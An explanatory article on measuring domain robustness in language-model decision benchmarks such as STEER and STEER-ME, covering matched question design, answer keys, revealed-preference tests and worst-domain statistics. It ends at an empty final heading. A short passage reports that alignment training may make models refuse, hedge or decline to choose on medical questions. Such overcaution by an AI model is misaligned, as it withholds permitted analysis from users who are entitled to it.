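# Domain robustness in language-model decisions: measuring and explaining gaps between average and worst-case accuracy

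## What domain robustness means, with two worked decisions

Domain robustness is a language model's ability to handle one kind of decision equally well whatever its subject. Language models are the AI programs that process and produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people use them for advice on money, work and health. Many of the decisions people ask about share the same logic. For example, comparing a fixed salary with a lower salary plus a possible bonus takes the same arithmetic as comparing two slot machines. If only the subject changes, the right answer stays the same, so a model that can find it in one case should find it in the other. Yet accuracy can vary with the subject, sometimes by a lot.

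In *Rationality Report Cards*, a talk on an early benchmark of such decisions, Leyton-Brown describes two choices given to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The first was between two slot machines. The model calculated the expected profit of each, with small multiplication errors that made no difference, and picked the better one. The second was between two job offers. Job P paid $96,480 a year, and Job Q paid $88,973 plus a 95.24% chance of a $7,047 bonus. The model correctly calculated Job Q's expected pay as $95,684.56, but then wrongly ranked it above Job P's and recommended Job Q. According to Leyton-Brown, the model consistently struggled with job-market problems.

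People's accuracy can also depend on details that don't affect the correct answer. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In some of the problems, a landmark lies north of a person, the person turns around, and the question is where the landmark lies now. The answer is still north. People scored 64% when the landmark was far away, like a city, and 58% when it was nearby, like a painting. The difference is small, but the logic is the same in both cases. The model whose answers best matched the human ones also did worse with the nearby objects.

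### A project that has gone wrong

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind Leyton-Brown's talk, tests how far language models follow the textbook rules of economic decision-making, one rule at a time. The two decisions worked through below are sample questions from its appendix.

In the first decision, you manage a project that has already cost your company $500,000. According to a new analysis, its revenue will be $700,000, and continuing it would cost another $800,000. Do you continue or abandon it?

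The $500,000 is a sunk cost: money or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. From today onward, continuing brings in $700,000 and costs $800,000, a loss of $100,000. Abandoning costs nothing more. So the answer is to abandon. Adding the past back in changes both totals and leaves the comparison alone, since the company ends up $600,000 down if it continues and $500,000 down if it stops. With S for the money already spent, C for the cost still to come and R for the revenue still to come, the advantage of continuing is

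(R − C − S) − (−S) = R − C

and S drops out. It could be five dollars or five million. The sunk cost fallacy consists in letting S back in, usually on the thought that stopping now would waste it.

The opposite error is to abandon a project that is worth continuing. If continuing cost only $600,000, it would gain $100,000 and be the right decision, even though the project as a whole would still lose $400,000. Leyton-Brown shows GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, making this error. A manager had put $700 million into a project, projected gains had fallen to $473 million, and an update would cost $400 million. The model wrote that sunk costs should not affect the decision, but then advised abandoning the project, which would give up $73 million. A model that has only learned to recommend abandoning projects with sunk costs will answer many such questions correctly without having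 the skill.

The original question can be moved to a hospital that is developing a diagnostic test, with the same three numbers. The answer is still to abandon, provided that only money counts. A reader could fairly object that the test may save lives, which the revenue figure leaves out. The hospital version has to rule out that benefit, or the decision is no longer the same.

### A choice between treatments

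The second decision involves chance, so it uses expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good or bad it is. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, and the textbook rule is to take the option with the highest sum.

A doctor has to choose a treatment for a patient whose condition is serious but not life-threatening. Treatment A has an 80% chance of a moderate improvement with minimal side effects (utility 56) and a 20% chance of no effect (utility 0). Treatment B has a 30% chance of a complete cure (utility 124) and a 70% chance of significant side effects without any improvement (utility −18). Then:

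- Treatment A: 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 0 = 44.8
- Treatment B: 0.3 × 124 + 0.7 × (−18) = 37.2 − 12.6 = 24.6

Treatment A is better by 20.2. The question needs no medical knowledge, because every fact that bears on the answer is in the text.

A retailer faces the same choice when deciding which of two towns to open a shop in. Town A offers an 80% chance of a $56,000 profit and a 20% chance of breaking even. Town B offers a 30% chance of a $124,000 profit and a 70% chance of losing $18,000. The expected profit is $44,800 in Town A and $24,600 in Town B, so the retailer should pick Town A.

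The business decision is almost the same as the medical one, but its numbers are in dollars. The medical numbers are utilities, which are supposed to include how much the patient minds each outcome. Treating dollars as utilities assumes that the retailer is risk-neutral, meaning that a gamble is worth exactly its expected payoff to them, with no discount for uncertainty. Raman and colleagues make this assumption throughout because it is an easily understood reference point, though they say they do not think it is right for every circumstance. The assumption does not change the choice between the two towns, because Town A has both the higher expected profit and the narrower spread, so a risk-averse retailer would pick it too.

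In other questions it matters more. One of the job-offer examples in the same appendix gives a choice between a certain salary of $75,972 and a salary of $69,183 with a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus. The second job is worth about $77,972 on average. Someone with rent to pay might sensibly prefer the first, but the question is which job maximizes expected salary, so the correct answer is the second. The treatment question doesn't say what to maximize. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10 is quite different in dollars than in units of life-saving medicine.

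### The terms, and what an average can hide

An *element* is one testable decision skill, such as ignoring sunk costs or maximizing expected utility; Raman and colleagues list 64. The *domain* is the subject matter of the decision. *STEER-ME*, a successor benchmark on microeconomics (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), uses ten: consumer goods, medicine, finance, education, technology, entertainment, environmental policy, politics, sports and gambling. A *template* is a question text that yields many test questions when someone changes its numbers or details. Most STEER-ME templates have labeled blanks that a program fills with numbers. The *answer key* is the option that the benchmark counts as correct. Whether that option is right depends on the benchmark's assumptions, such as risk neutrality.

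Changing a question's wording can change a model's answer even when the domain stays the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) kept each scenario fixed and stated its odds in two equivalent ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. Across seven models, the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of those changes were to or from "uncertain"; flips between yes and no made up 0.63% of all cases. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) also reports large differences in accuracy between equivalent statements of the same task. So if the medical and business questions also differ in phrasing, the difference in their scores combines the effects of domain and wording.

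Subjects can also differ in the knowledge they require. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of science problems, pairs questions from different fields that have the same solution steps but no facts in common. A model could fail one question in a pair only because it lacks a fact. Missing knowledge is a much weaker explanation for failures on the two decisions above, where the question supplies the facts.

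The basic score is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the option in the key. From it come three further numbers, all for a single element:

- *Average accuracy* is the mean of the model's accuracies across domains, with each domain counting equally.
- *Worst-domain accuracy* is the lowest accuracy it reaches in any domain. This is the quantity that Raman and colleagues call domain robustness.
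- The *domain gap* is average accuracy minus worst-domain accuracy.

The scores below are invented. They show how two imaginary models perform on one element, maximizing expected utility. Each question has two options, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Domain | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 92% | 84% |
| Finance | 90% | 83% |
| Sport | 91% | 85% |
| Gambling | 93% | 82% |
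| Medicine | 54% | 81% |
| **Average accuracy** | **84%** | **83%** |
| **Worst-domain accuracy** | **54%** | **81%** |
| **Domain gap** | **30 points** | **2 points** |

On the averages, Model X comes out slightly ahead. In medicine it does little better than a coin.

This average weights the five domains equally. If a benchmark instead pooled all its questions, and only 5% were medical with the rest spread evenly over the other four domains, Model X would score about 90%, and its weakness would be even harder to see.

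A user who works in only one domain needs the score for that domain, and once they have it, neither the average nor the worst case adds much. A sports analyst should take Model X, which scores 91% on sports against Model Y's 85%, and can ignore its weakness in medicine. A clinic should take Model Y, and choosing by the average would be a serious mistake. The worst case is more useful to a user whose domain has not been tested, such as a veterinary practice. Model X's 54% is evidence that its skill does not always carry over to a new subject, but its accuracy in an untested domain could be even lower.

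### How developers train a model

The proposed explanations for domain gaps involve different stages of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in more detail. In pretraining, developers train a model on an immense collection of text, often with images and audio, and the model gradually learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The *coverage* of a kind of problem is how often and in how many forms it appears in this material. Coverage could well be uneven, because nobody ensures that the internet contains as many worked examples of gambles about medicine as about casinos.

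In post-training, which comes next, developers may train the model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from checking whether the answer is correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it reflects which outputs people prefer. *Alignment training* is the part of post-training that shapes how a model behaves rather than what it can do, although the line between the two is not sharp. For example, Anthropic (2026) says it post-trained its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to be an effective assistant whose behavior fits the values in the company's "constitution", a document on how its models should act.

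Alignment training may produce *caution*, a tendency to refuse, hedge, or prefer the safer option or inaction. These habits can affect a score in different ways. In the treatment question, a model that prefers the safer option will choose Treatment A and match the key, while a model that declines to choose will get no credit. In the job-offer question with the $15,882 bonus, a model that prefers the safer option will choose the certain salary, which is wrong according to the key.

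### The observation behind the question

In 2024 Raman and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo committed the sunk cost fallacy most often in questions about investing in medical projects, and that GPT-4 Turbo was worst at maximizing expected utility when the options were medical treatments. They conjectured that the second result arose because medicine was treated as a sensitive subject during RLHF.

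Both models are now old, and newer ones may not behave this way. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They measured willingness to take risks, not accuracy, so their results bear on domain gaps only indirectly. In four of the families, the story around a gamble shifted the older model's choices in 5 to 13 of 21 test conditions. The newer model in each of those families responded to nearly every story as it did to bare numbers, except for one about a pension-fund investment. Claude Opus 5, which they tested separately, was still strongly sensitive to the scenario.

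Uneven coverage and caution are the two main candidates for explaining a gap. The questions in one domain may also be harder or less clear than the questions meant to match them in another, or the low score may be due to chance.

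## Writing the same decision in several domains

If a model scores lower on medical questions than on financial ones, the medical questions may have been harder. To rule that out, a test writer needs versions of the same decision that differ in subject and as little else as possible. STEER and STEER-ME, which come from largely the same research group, produce their questions differently, and STEER-ME's questions come closer to meeting this requirement.

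### How the two benchmarks produce their questions

For STEER, Raman and colleagues wrote separate templates for each domain. Each template consists of a sample question and instructions on what a good question contains, such as a probability for every outcome. The researchers gave each template to GPT-4 Turbo many times to generate new questions in the same style.

Every template also has a grade level from 1 to 13 for difficulty. The researchers tried to keep templates of the same grade about equally hard, though they call their choice of grades somewhat arbitrary. A program then removed badly formatted questions. Two people checked a random tenth of the rest and judged 98.54% of those valid.

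A valid question tests the intended skill at the intended level, but it may still be harder or easier than the questions in other domains. For example, STEER has two sample questions on maximizing expected utility, one about job offers and one about medical devices. The medical question takes more work because both of its options involve chance, while only one of the job question's two options does. STEER puts the two questions in different grades for this reason, but its definition of domain robustness doesn't mention grades. If an element's medical templates are at a higher grade than its job templates, accuracy could be lowest in medicine only because those questions have more outcomes.

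The numbers can also make one domain harder than another. A model gets the job-offer question with the $15,882 bonus wrong if it undervalues the better job by 3%, whereas it would take an error of about 45% to reverse the ranking of the doctor's two treatments. If these margins were typical of their domains, a model whose arithmetic was equally inaccurate in both would seem worse at job decisions than at medical ones.

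Even a low rate of faulty questions can matter if the faults cluster in one domain. The element with the lowest share of valid questions, at 97%, was avoiding the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. If its questions were spread evenly over five domains and all the faulty ones fell in one, 15% of that domain's questions would be faulty, enough to make its accuracy the lowest by a clear margin.

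For STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues instead took one question and carried it into the other domains:

1. They wrote a template by hand, usually with labeled fields in place of the numbers.
2. A language model, mostly GPT-4o, rewrote the template for each of the other domains, with instructions to keep the same fields.
3. The researchers read every rewritten template and corrected it where necessary, because the model did not always preserve the economic meaning.
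4. The model rewrote the results from different perspectives, such as the first person or a woman in the third person.
5. As a further check, the researchers filled in the fields and had a model solve the questions, which could expose mistakes in the wording or the numbers. They used this step only to correct mistakes, since using it to adjust the difficulty would have biased the benchmark.
6. The model wrote more versions of each template, changing words and objects but keeping the domain, perspective and fields.
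7. A program filled each template with 20 sets of random values, calculated the answers and added the options.

One resulting pair has a question about Sophie buying textbooks and another about John buying hockey sticks. Each question gives a demand function and a price, and asks for the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a buyer was willing to pay and what they paid. The sentences are almost the same apart from the goods and the buyers. The researchers spot-checked 500 finished templates for each element and found that 99.88% were valid. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the questions for three elements from scratch, and the tested models scored about the same, so the results probably don't depend much on which model writes the questions.

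The match still isn't exact. Sophie and John differ in gender as well as in what they buy, and because the program fills each template separately, they may also face different prices. These differences should average out over thousands of questions, unless realistic values for textbooks make the arithmetic easier than realistic values for hockey sticks. The researchers also dropped combinations that made no sense, such as questions about welfare theorems set in gambling, so not every element appears in all ten domains. The averages for gambling and medicine may therefore cover different skills, so a fair comparison has to be between domains on the same element.

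### A checklist and a matched set

To compare domains, a test writer should keep the following the same in all of them:

- the probabilities and payoffs, and the unit of the payoffs
- the number of options, the number of outcomes in each, and their order
- the margin between the best option and the next best (identical numbers guarantee this, but random ones need a check)
- how often the riskier option is the correct one
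- the wording and length, apart from the few words that set the subject
- who is deciding, and for whom
- the instruction about what to maximize
- how much outside knowledge the question requires, ideally none

Here are three questions that meet these conditions:

- **Finance.** An investor must choose between two funds. Fund A has a 90% chance of a result with utility 50 and a 10% chance of a result with utility 20. Fund B has a 60% chance of a result with utility 90 and a 40% chance of a result with utility 5. The utilities include everything that matters to the investor. Which fund has the higher expected utility?
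- **Medicine.** A patient must choose between two treatments. Treatment A has a 90% chance of a result with utility 50 and a 10% chance of a result with utility 20. Treatment B has a 60% chance of a result with utility 90 and a 40% chance of a result with utility 5. The utilities include everything that matters to the patient. Which treatment has the higher expected utility?
- **Sport.** An athlete must choose between two programs. Program A has a 90% chance of a result with utility 50 and a 10% chance of a result with utility 20. Program B has a 60% chance of a result with utility 90 and a 40% chance of a result with utility 5. The utilities include everything that matters to the athlete. Which program has the higher expected utility?

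Option A has an expected utility of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47, and option B has 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56, so the answer is B in all three domains.

One set is not enough, because B is also the riskier option. A model that calculates correctly about funds and training programs but always picks the safer treatment would score 100% in finance and sport and 0% in medicine. If the utility of 90 is changed to 60, option B drops to 38, the safer option becomes correct, and the same model would score 100% in all three domains. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, it would score 50% in medicine, which correctly reflects that it ignores the numbers there. The test should also swap the order of the options, in case the model favors whichever comes first.

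Tight matching can hide gaps between domains. The medical question above contains hardly any medicine, and a model may well handle it as an arithmetic problem that includes the word "treatment". Real patients have symptoms, histories and families, and a test without these details would miss any gap that depends on them. Raman and colleagues concede that STEER's domains barely touch the complexity of real situations. A reasonable compromise is to start with the bare version and add the story a sentence or two at a time, adding a comparable amount to each domain. If accuracy falls in medicine but not elsewhere, the writer can see which addition caused the drop.

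### Whether the answer key holds in every domain

Matching doesn't help if the option in the answer key is right in one domain and debatable in another. STEER bases its key on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and on risk neutrality about money. The axioms are conditions on preferences between gambles. One of them is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Someone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The axioms don't require risk neutrality, but Raman and colleagues added it because the axioms alone sometimes leave more than one answer open.

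When a question states the utilities and asks which option has the highest expected utility, assuming risk neutrality does no harm, because the answer is just arithmetic. A cautious patient has no reason to answer differently, since the utilities already reflect their attitude to risk. Utilities can be measured with a method called the standard gamble, in which a person compares the certainty of living with a condition to a gamble between full health and death. If the two seem equally good when the chance of full health is 80%, the condition has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. A person who dreads the gamble will demand better odds, which gives the condition a higher utility, so penalizing risky options again would count that dread twice.

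The answer key is easier to dispute when a question states years of life or chances of survival. Suppose Treatment C gives a patient 10 more years for certain, while Treatment D gives an even chance of 22 years or immediate death. D gives 11 years on average, so it is the correct answer under a risk-neutral key. Many people would choose C, and that choice is consistent with expected utility theory. If a patient values a span of life at the square root of its length, so that each extra year adds a little less than the one before, C has an expected utility of 3.16 and D only 2.35. Choosing C maximizes this patient's expected utility, just as choosing D maximizes a risk-neutral patient's, so a benchmark that marks C wrong penalizes a preference.

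The risk-neutral key does have support in health economics. Economists often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply time alive by a weight for quality of life. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that the standard version assumes risk neutrality, which means that one extra year for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of zero or two extra years. This assumption is easiest to defend when a health service is choosing for a large population, because individual gains and losses average out, which they can't do for a single patient. If 10,000 people take Treatment D, they will gain close to 110,000 years in total, compared with 100,000 under Treatment C.

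Turner and colleagues also report that people consistently depart from risk neutrality in studies of survival gambles. A newer method, the Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness framework, drops the assumption of risk neutrality and adjusts QALYs for people's attitudes to risk. So for a question about one patient's survival, the risk-neutral answer is one defensible choice among several. Asking which treatment gives the most expected years of life would leave only one correct answer.

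People may also reasonably take different attitudes to risk in different parts of life, in which case no single answer key could serve every domain. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked people how likely they were to do risky things in five areas: finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. People who took risks in one area did not necessarily take them in another. Using a shorter version of the questionnaire, Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, found that risk taking varied seven times as much within a person as between people.

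That supports separate answer keys less than it seems to. Weber and colleagues traced the differences between areas mostly to how dangerous and rewarding people thought the activities were, not to a change in how they felt about a given amount of danger. A benchmark question can state the dangers and rewards, which should remove most of that variation. The questionnaire also covers little medicine because, as *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of medical risk attitudes in the United States, points out, its health items are limited to preventive behavior and leave out choices about care.

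A question's final sentence can also put the answer key in doubt. In one example from STEER's appendix, a medical professional chooses between two treatments for a chronic condition. Treatment A guarantees a moderate improvement (utility 50) with a mild side effect (utility −10). Treatment B brings a significant improvement (utility 100) with a risk of a severe but rare side effect (utility −50). The text gives no probability for the severe side effect, and the final sentence is about which treatment the professional would be more inclined to recommend.

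Treatment B has the higher expected utility, and we can tell this without knowing the exact probability of its rare, severe side effect. Treatment A is worth 50 − 10 = 40. Let p be the probability of the severe side effect. If the side effect comes on top of the improvement, Treatment B is worth 100 − 50p, which is at least 50 whatever p is. If the side effect replaces the improvement, B is worth 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 40%, and a side effect described as rare would be less likely than that.

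The word "recommend" is a bigger problem, because in a medical setting it can easily turn a calculation into a request for professional judgment. A careful doctor might want to know how bad the severe side effect is, whether it is reversible and what the patient thinks of it before recommending anything. A model that asks for those facts, or suggests starting with the milder treatment, hasn't made an arithmetic error. The paper doesn't show that this illustration was ever a test question, so we can't use it to explain any of STEER's scores.

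Other illustrations in the appendix vary in the same way. One about job offers and one about card games specify what to maximize, while one about treatments and one about investments don't. If the actual test questions followed this pattern, some of the errors in medicine could come from a missing instruction. However, GPT-4 Turbo's medical answers showed no consistent preference for or against risk, and a model with a reasonable dislike of medical risk would have leaned toward the safer treatment.

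### Tests that need no answer key

When no answer is clearly correct, a tester can still check whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes doing this with revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer people's preferences from their choices. The tester asks the model to make many choices, then checks whether any sensible set of preferences could have produced all of them.

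Suppose a model buys supplies for a clinic with a budget of $1,200. The tester asks what it would buy under each of two price lists:

| | Price of gloves | Price of masks | Boxes chosen | Cost | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List 1** | $10 | $20 | 20 gloves, 50 masks | $1,200 | $900 |
| **List 2** | $20 | $10 | 50 gloves, 20 masks | $1,200 | $900 |

Under List 1, the model bought 20 boxes of gloves and 50 of masks when it could have bought 50 of gloves and 20 of masks with $300 to spare, so it apparently prefers the first combination. Under List 2 it did the reverse. Assuming that more supplies are always better, no fixed preferences can explain both choices. If the model had bought 80 boxes of the cheaper item and 20 of the more expensive one each time, the choices would not conflict, because it could not have afforded either purchase under the other list.

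The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Let *x* be a bundle of goods that the model chose at one set of prices, and *y* a bundle that it chose at another. If *y* cost no more than *x* when the model chose *x*, that choice directly reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. If the model's choices reveal a preference for *x* over *y* and for *y* over *z*, they also reveal a preference for *x* over *z* through a chain. GARP requires that whenever the choices reveal a preference for *x* over *y*, directly or through a chain, *x* cost at least as much as *y* when the model chose *y*. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Choices that satisfy GARP would therefore pass any other test of utility maximization.

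GARP is pass or fail, so researchers often use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to measure how badly a set of choices fails. To calculate it, the tester counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction *e* of what the model spent. The CCEI is the highest *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the clinic example, each rejected bundle cost $900 out of $1,200, so the CCEI is 0.75, which means roughly that the model wasted up to a quarter of its budget.

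Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1, its perfect score, even when GARP fails. This can happen when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one, because the slightest tightening of the budget removes the comparison. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this, provided the model spends its whole budget and treats each choice separately.

Andrews's more important advice about domains is to keep the role and setting fixed within each batch of choices, and to run other batches in different settings, such as groceries or retirement savings. Andrews also recommends describing the same budget in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers as failures. The role itself may matter. In a 2025 experiment by Wen that Andrews cites, models satisfied GARP much less often when prompted with a specialist persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

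Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5 Turbo in four domains. The model had to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets (risk), a reward today and a reward in a month (time), a payment to oneself and a payment to a stranger (social), or meat and tomatoes (food). The researchers repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times. They then changed how they stated the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", without changing the budgets. In another variation, the model had to pick from 11 listed options. The table gives the average CCEI in each domain and the domain gap.

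| | Risk | Time | Social | Food | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo, original wording** | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo, prices reworded** | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 | 0.146 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11 options** | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 | 0.071 |
| **People, original wording** | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.011 |

With the original wording, the model was almost perfectly consistent in every domain, and more consistent than people. The test was demanding, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The gap between domains depended heavily on the format. It was practically zero with the original wording. When the prices were reworded, the gap was large, and the model did worst in the social domain, which involved money for strangers. When the options were listed, the gap was moderate, and the model did worst in the food domain,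 which involved meat and tomatoes. A tester who tried only one format could have reached any of these three conclusions. People also became less consistent in the new formats, but by less than the model did.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the broader lesson may still hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results from revealed-preference tests of language models still depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

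### What coherence tests miss

A model can pass these tests even if its choices don't depend on what the goods are. If it always spends half its money on each good, it satisfies GARP perfectly, even when one good is an effective drug and the other a useless one. Something similar may explain the high scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chen and colleagues estimated the preferences that best fitted its choices and found almost the same ones in all four domains. It gave the two goods nearly equal weight, with 0.501 on meat, for instance, and 0.512 on its own payment over a stranger's. People put 0.735 on their own payment. The model may have handled every good as an abstract commodity, which makes its choices consistent across domains but doesn't show good judgment in any of them.

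Coherent preferences can also serve bad aims, as Andrews stresses. A model that reliably preferred the more harmful of two treatments would pass a coherence test. Testing each domain separately also doesn't show whether the model treats the same decision alike in both. It could be perfectly consistent within money and within medicine while taking far more risk in one than the other. To detect this, a tester has to compare the preferences across domains, then decide whether the difference is a fault or a sensible response to the subject.

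*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) separates these issues by giving models tasks with conflicting goals. In one task, the model assigns work to people and has to trade efficiency against equality. Each test produces three scores. The litmus score describes the model's tendency, such as how much efficiency it gives up for equality. The reliability score measures how coherent its choices are. The competency score measures how well the model does the same or a very similar task when given a single goal, so that there is a correct answer.

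Interpreting the tendency requires both the reliability and competency scores. A model that answers at random might seem to balance efficiency and equality, but its reliability score would reveal the randomness. A model that always follows some simple rule could look reliable, and only the competency score would show that it can't pursue either goal when asked. The researchers tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025 and found that most of the recent ones scored high on both. In a test of patience, the tendency hardly changed across 36 versions of the prompt. That result is more encouraging than those for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it concerns the models' preferences in a single kind of choice, not their accuracy across domains.

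The same approach could make a medical gap easier to interpret. A tester would first ask which treatment gives the most expected years of life, with matched questions about money and sport, and then repeat the choices without stating a goal. If the model answers the first set equally well in every domain but switches to safer options in medicine when no goal is stated, it has a different tendency in medicine rather than a lack of skill. If it also gets more of the first set wrong in medicine, it is weak either in the skill itself or in applying it to medicine.

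## Scoring the worst domain and telling a real gap from chance

Suppose a tester tests a model on matched questions in several domains. The average score is easy to calculate and interpret. The worst-domain score is harder to interpret, because the lowest of several scores tends to fall below the model's true accuracy by chance, even when the model is equally good in every domain.

### The scores

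Take a single element. Let D be the number of domains, n_d the number of questions in domain d, and c_d the number of those that the model gets right. Then:

- accuracy in domain d: A_d = c_d / n_d
- equal-weight average: Ā = (A_1 + … + A_D) / D
- pooled average: (c_1 + … + c_D) / (n_1 + … + n_D)
- worst-domain accuracy: W = the smallest A_d
- domain gap: G = Ā − W
- spread: S = √[((A_1 − Ā)² + … + (A_D − Ā)²) / (D − 1)], the standard deviation across domains

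The two averages are equal when every domain has the same number of questions. Models with the same gap can have different spreads. A model that scores 80% in four domains and 60% in the fifth has a gap of 16 points, and so does a model that scores 92%, 92%, 68%, 68% and 60%. The spread is 9 points for the first model and 15 for the second, which has three weak domains instead of one.

A score of 55% is barely better than guessing if the questions have two options, but it is more than twice the score expected from guessing if they have four. Normalized accuracy adjusts for this. Let A be exact-match accuracy and r the score expected from random guessing, which is 1/k for questions with k options.

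For STEER, Raman and colleagues give the formula (A − r)/r and say that its result lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct only with two options. With four, a perfect model would score (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3.

For STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues give one point for each right answer and subtract 1/(k − 1) for each wrong one. Their printed formula adds up these points without dividing by the number of questions. If we do divide, we get

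A − (1 − A)/(k − 1) = (A − r)/(1 − r)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, whatever the number of options. On a four-option test the two formulas give:

| Exact-match accuracy | (A − r)/r | (A − r)/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −0.33 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

The second formula, (A − r)/(1 − r), is more useful, and STEER may have used it. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.33 as closing a third of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, which is what 0.33 means under this formula.

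STEER also defines domain robustness as the minimum exact-match accuracy but plots the minimum normalized accuracy. If all domains have the same number of options, normalizing changes only the units, so a 30-point gap on four-option questions becomes a gap of 0.4. If the number of options varies, normalizing can change which domain is worst. For example, a model that scores 60% on two-option finance questions and 55% on four-option medical questions is worse at medicine by exact-match accuracy but worse at finance by normalized accuracy, which is 0.2 in finance and 0.4 in medicine.

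### Why the lowest score is too low

If five equally good students sit an exam, one of them will still come last. The same happens with domains.

A model's true accuracy is what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and the standard error is the typical distance between that and its measured accuracy. For n independent questions and accuracy A, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it beside every result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.75 in each of five domains, and the tester asks 100 independent questions in each. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25/100) = 0.043. On average, the lowest of five such scores falls 1.16 standard errors below the true accuracy, so the tester should expect a worst-domain accuracy of about 0.70, five points below the average, even though the model is equally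 accurate in every domain.

In practice the questions are rarely independent. A model that misreads one of STEER-ME's templates, for example, will probably get most of that template's 20 questions wrong. Say the 100 questions come from five templates, and answers within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the score then grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8. The standard error rises to 0.095 and the expected gap to 0.11, as if the tester had asked only 21 independent questions. More domains make the problem worse:

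| Domains, all with true accuracy 0.75 | Expected gap with 100 independent questions each | Expected gap with five templates of 20 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 5 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 7 points | 15 points |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but effects of this size do occur. Miller found that correcting for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each math problem in many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the corrected standard error was only 1.10 times as large.

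Making more questions from the same templates barely reduces the standard error. With five templates and an unlimited number of questions, the standard error in the example would still be 0.087. With 100 templates and one question from each, it would be 0.043. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) describes a similar problem in evaluations where one language model grades another. Standard errors that ignored factors such as the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding data made the resulting confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around a value that was still inaccurate.

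STEER has five templates for each combination of element, domain and grade. It tested 49 elements on 14 models, giving 686 pairs, and highlighted the pairs that varied most. As a rough calculation, suppose every pair had five domains, with a true accuracy of 0.75 and 100 independent questions in each. The largest of the 686 gaps would then be about 14 points by chance alone. If the questions in each domain instead came from five templates, so that their results were correlated, the largest gap would be about 30 points. A gap chosen because it is the largest therefore has to be very large to be good evidence of a real difference between domains.

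Differences in domain size add another distortion. Suppose five domains are equally easy for a model, but four have 100 questions and the fifth has 25. The small domain will come last about 31% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if all five were the same size. A benchmark with few medical questions could make medicine look weak for this reason alone.

The spread is also too high, though it is easier to correct. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied measures of how unequally a model performs across groups of people, including the difference between best and worst, the largest deviation from the average, and the variance. All of them overstated the true differences, and when the researchers divided 5,000 people into more and smaller groups, the overstatement grew. For the variance they give a simple correction, which is to subtract the average squared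 standard error:

corrected variance = S² − (SE_1² + … + SE_D²)/D

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. Say a model scores 80%, 78%, 75%, 73% and 69% in five domains with 100 independent questions each. The gap is 6 points, and the variance S² is 0.00185. The average squared standard error is 0.00186, so the corrected variance is zero and chance is enough to explain the differences between domains.

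### Testing a gap

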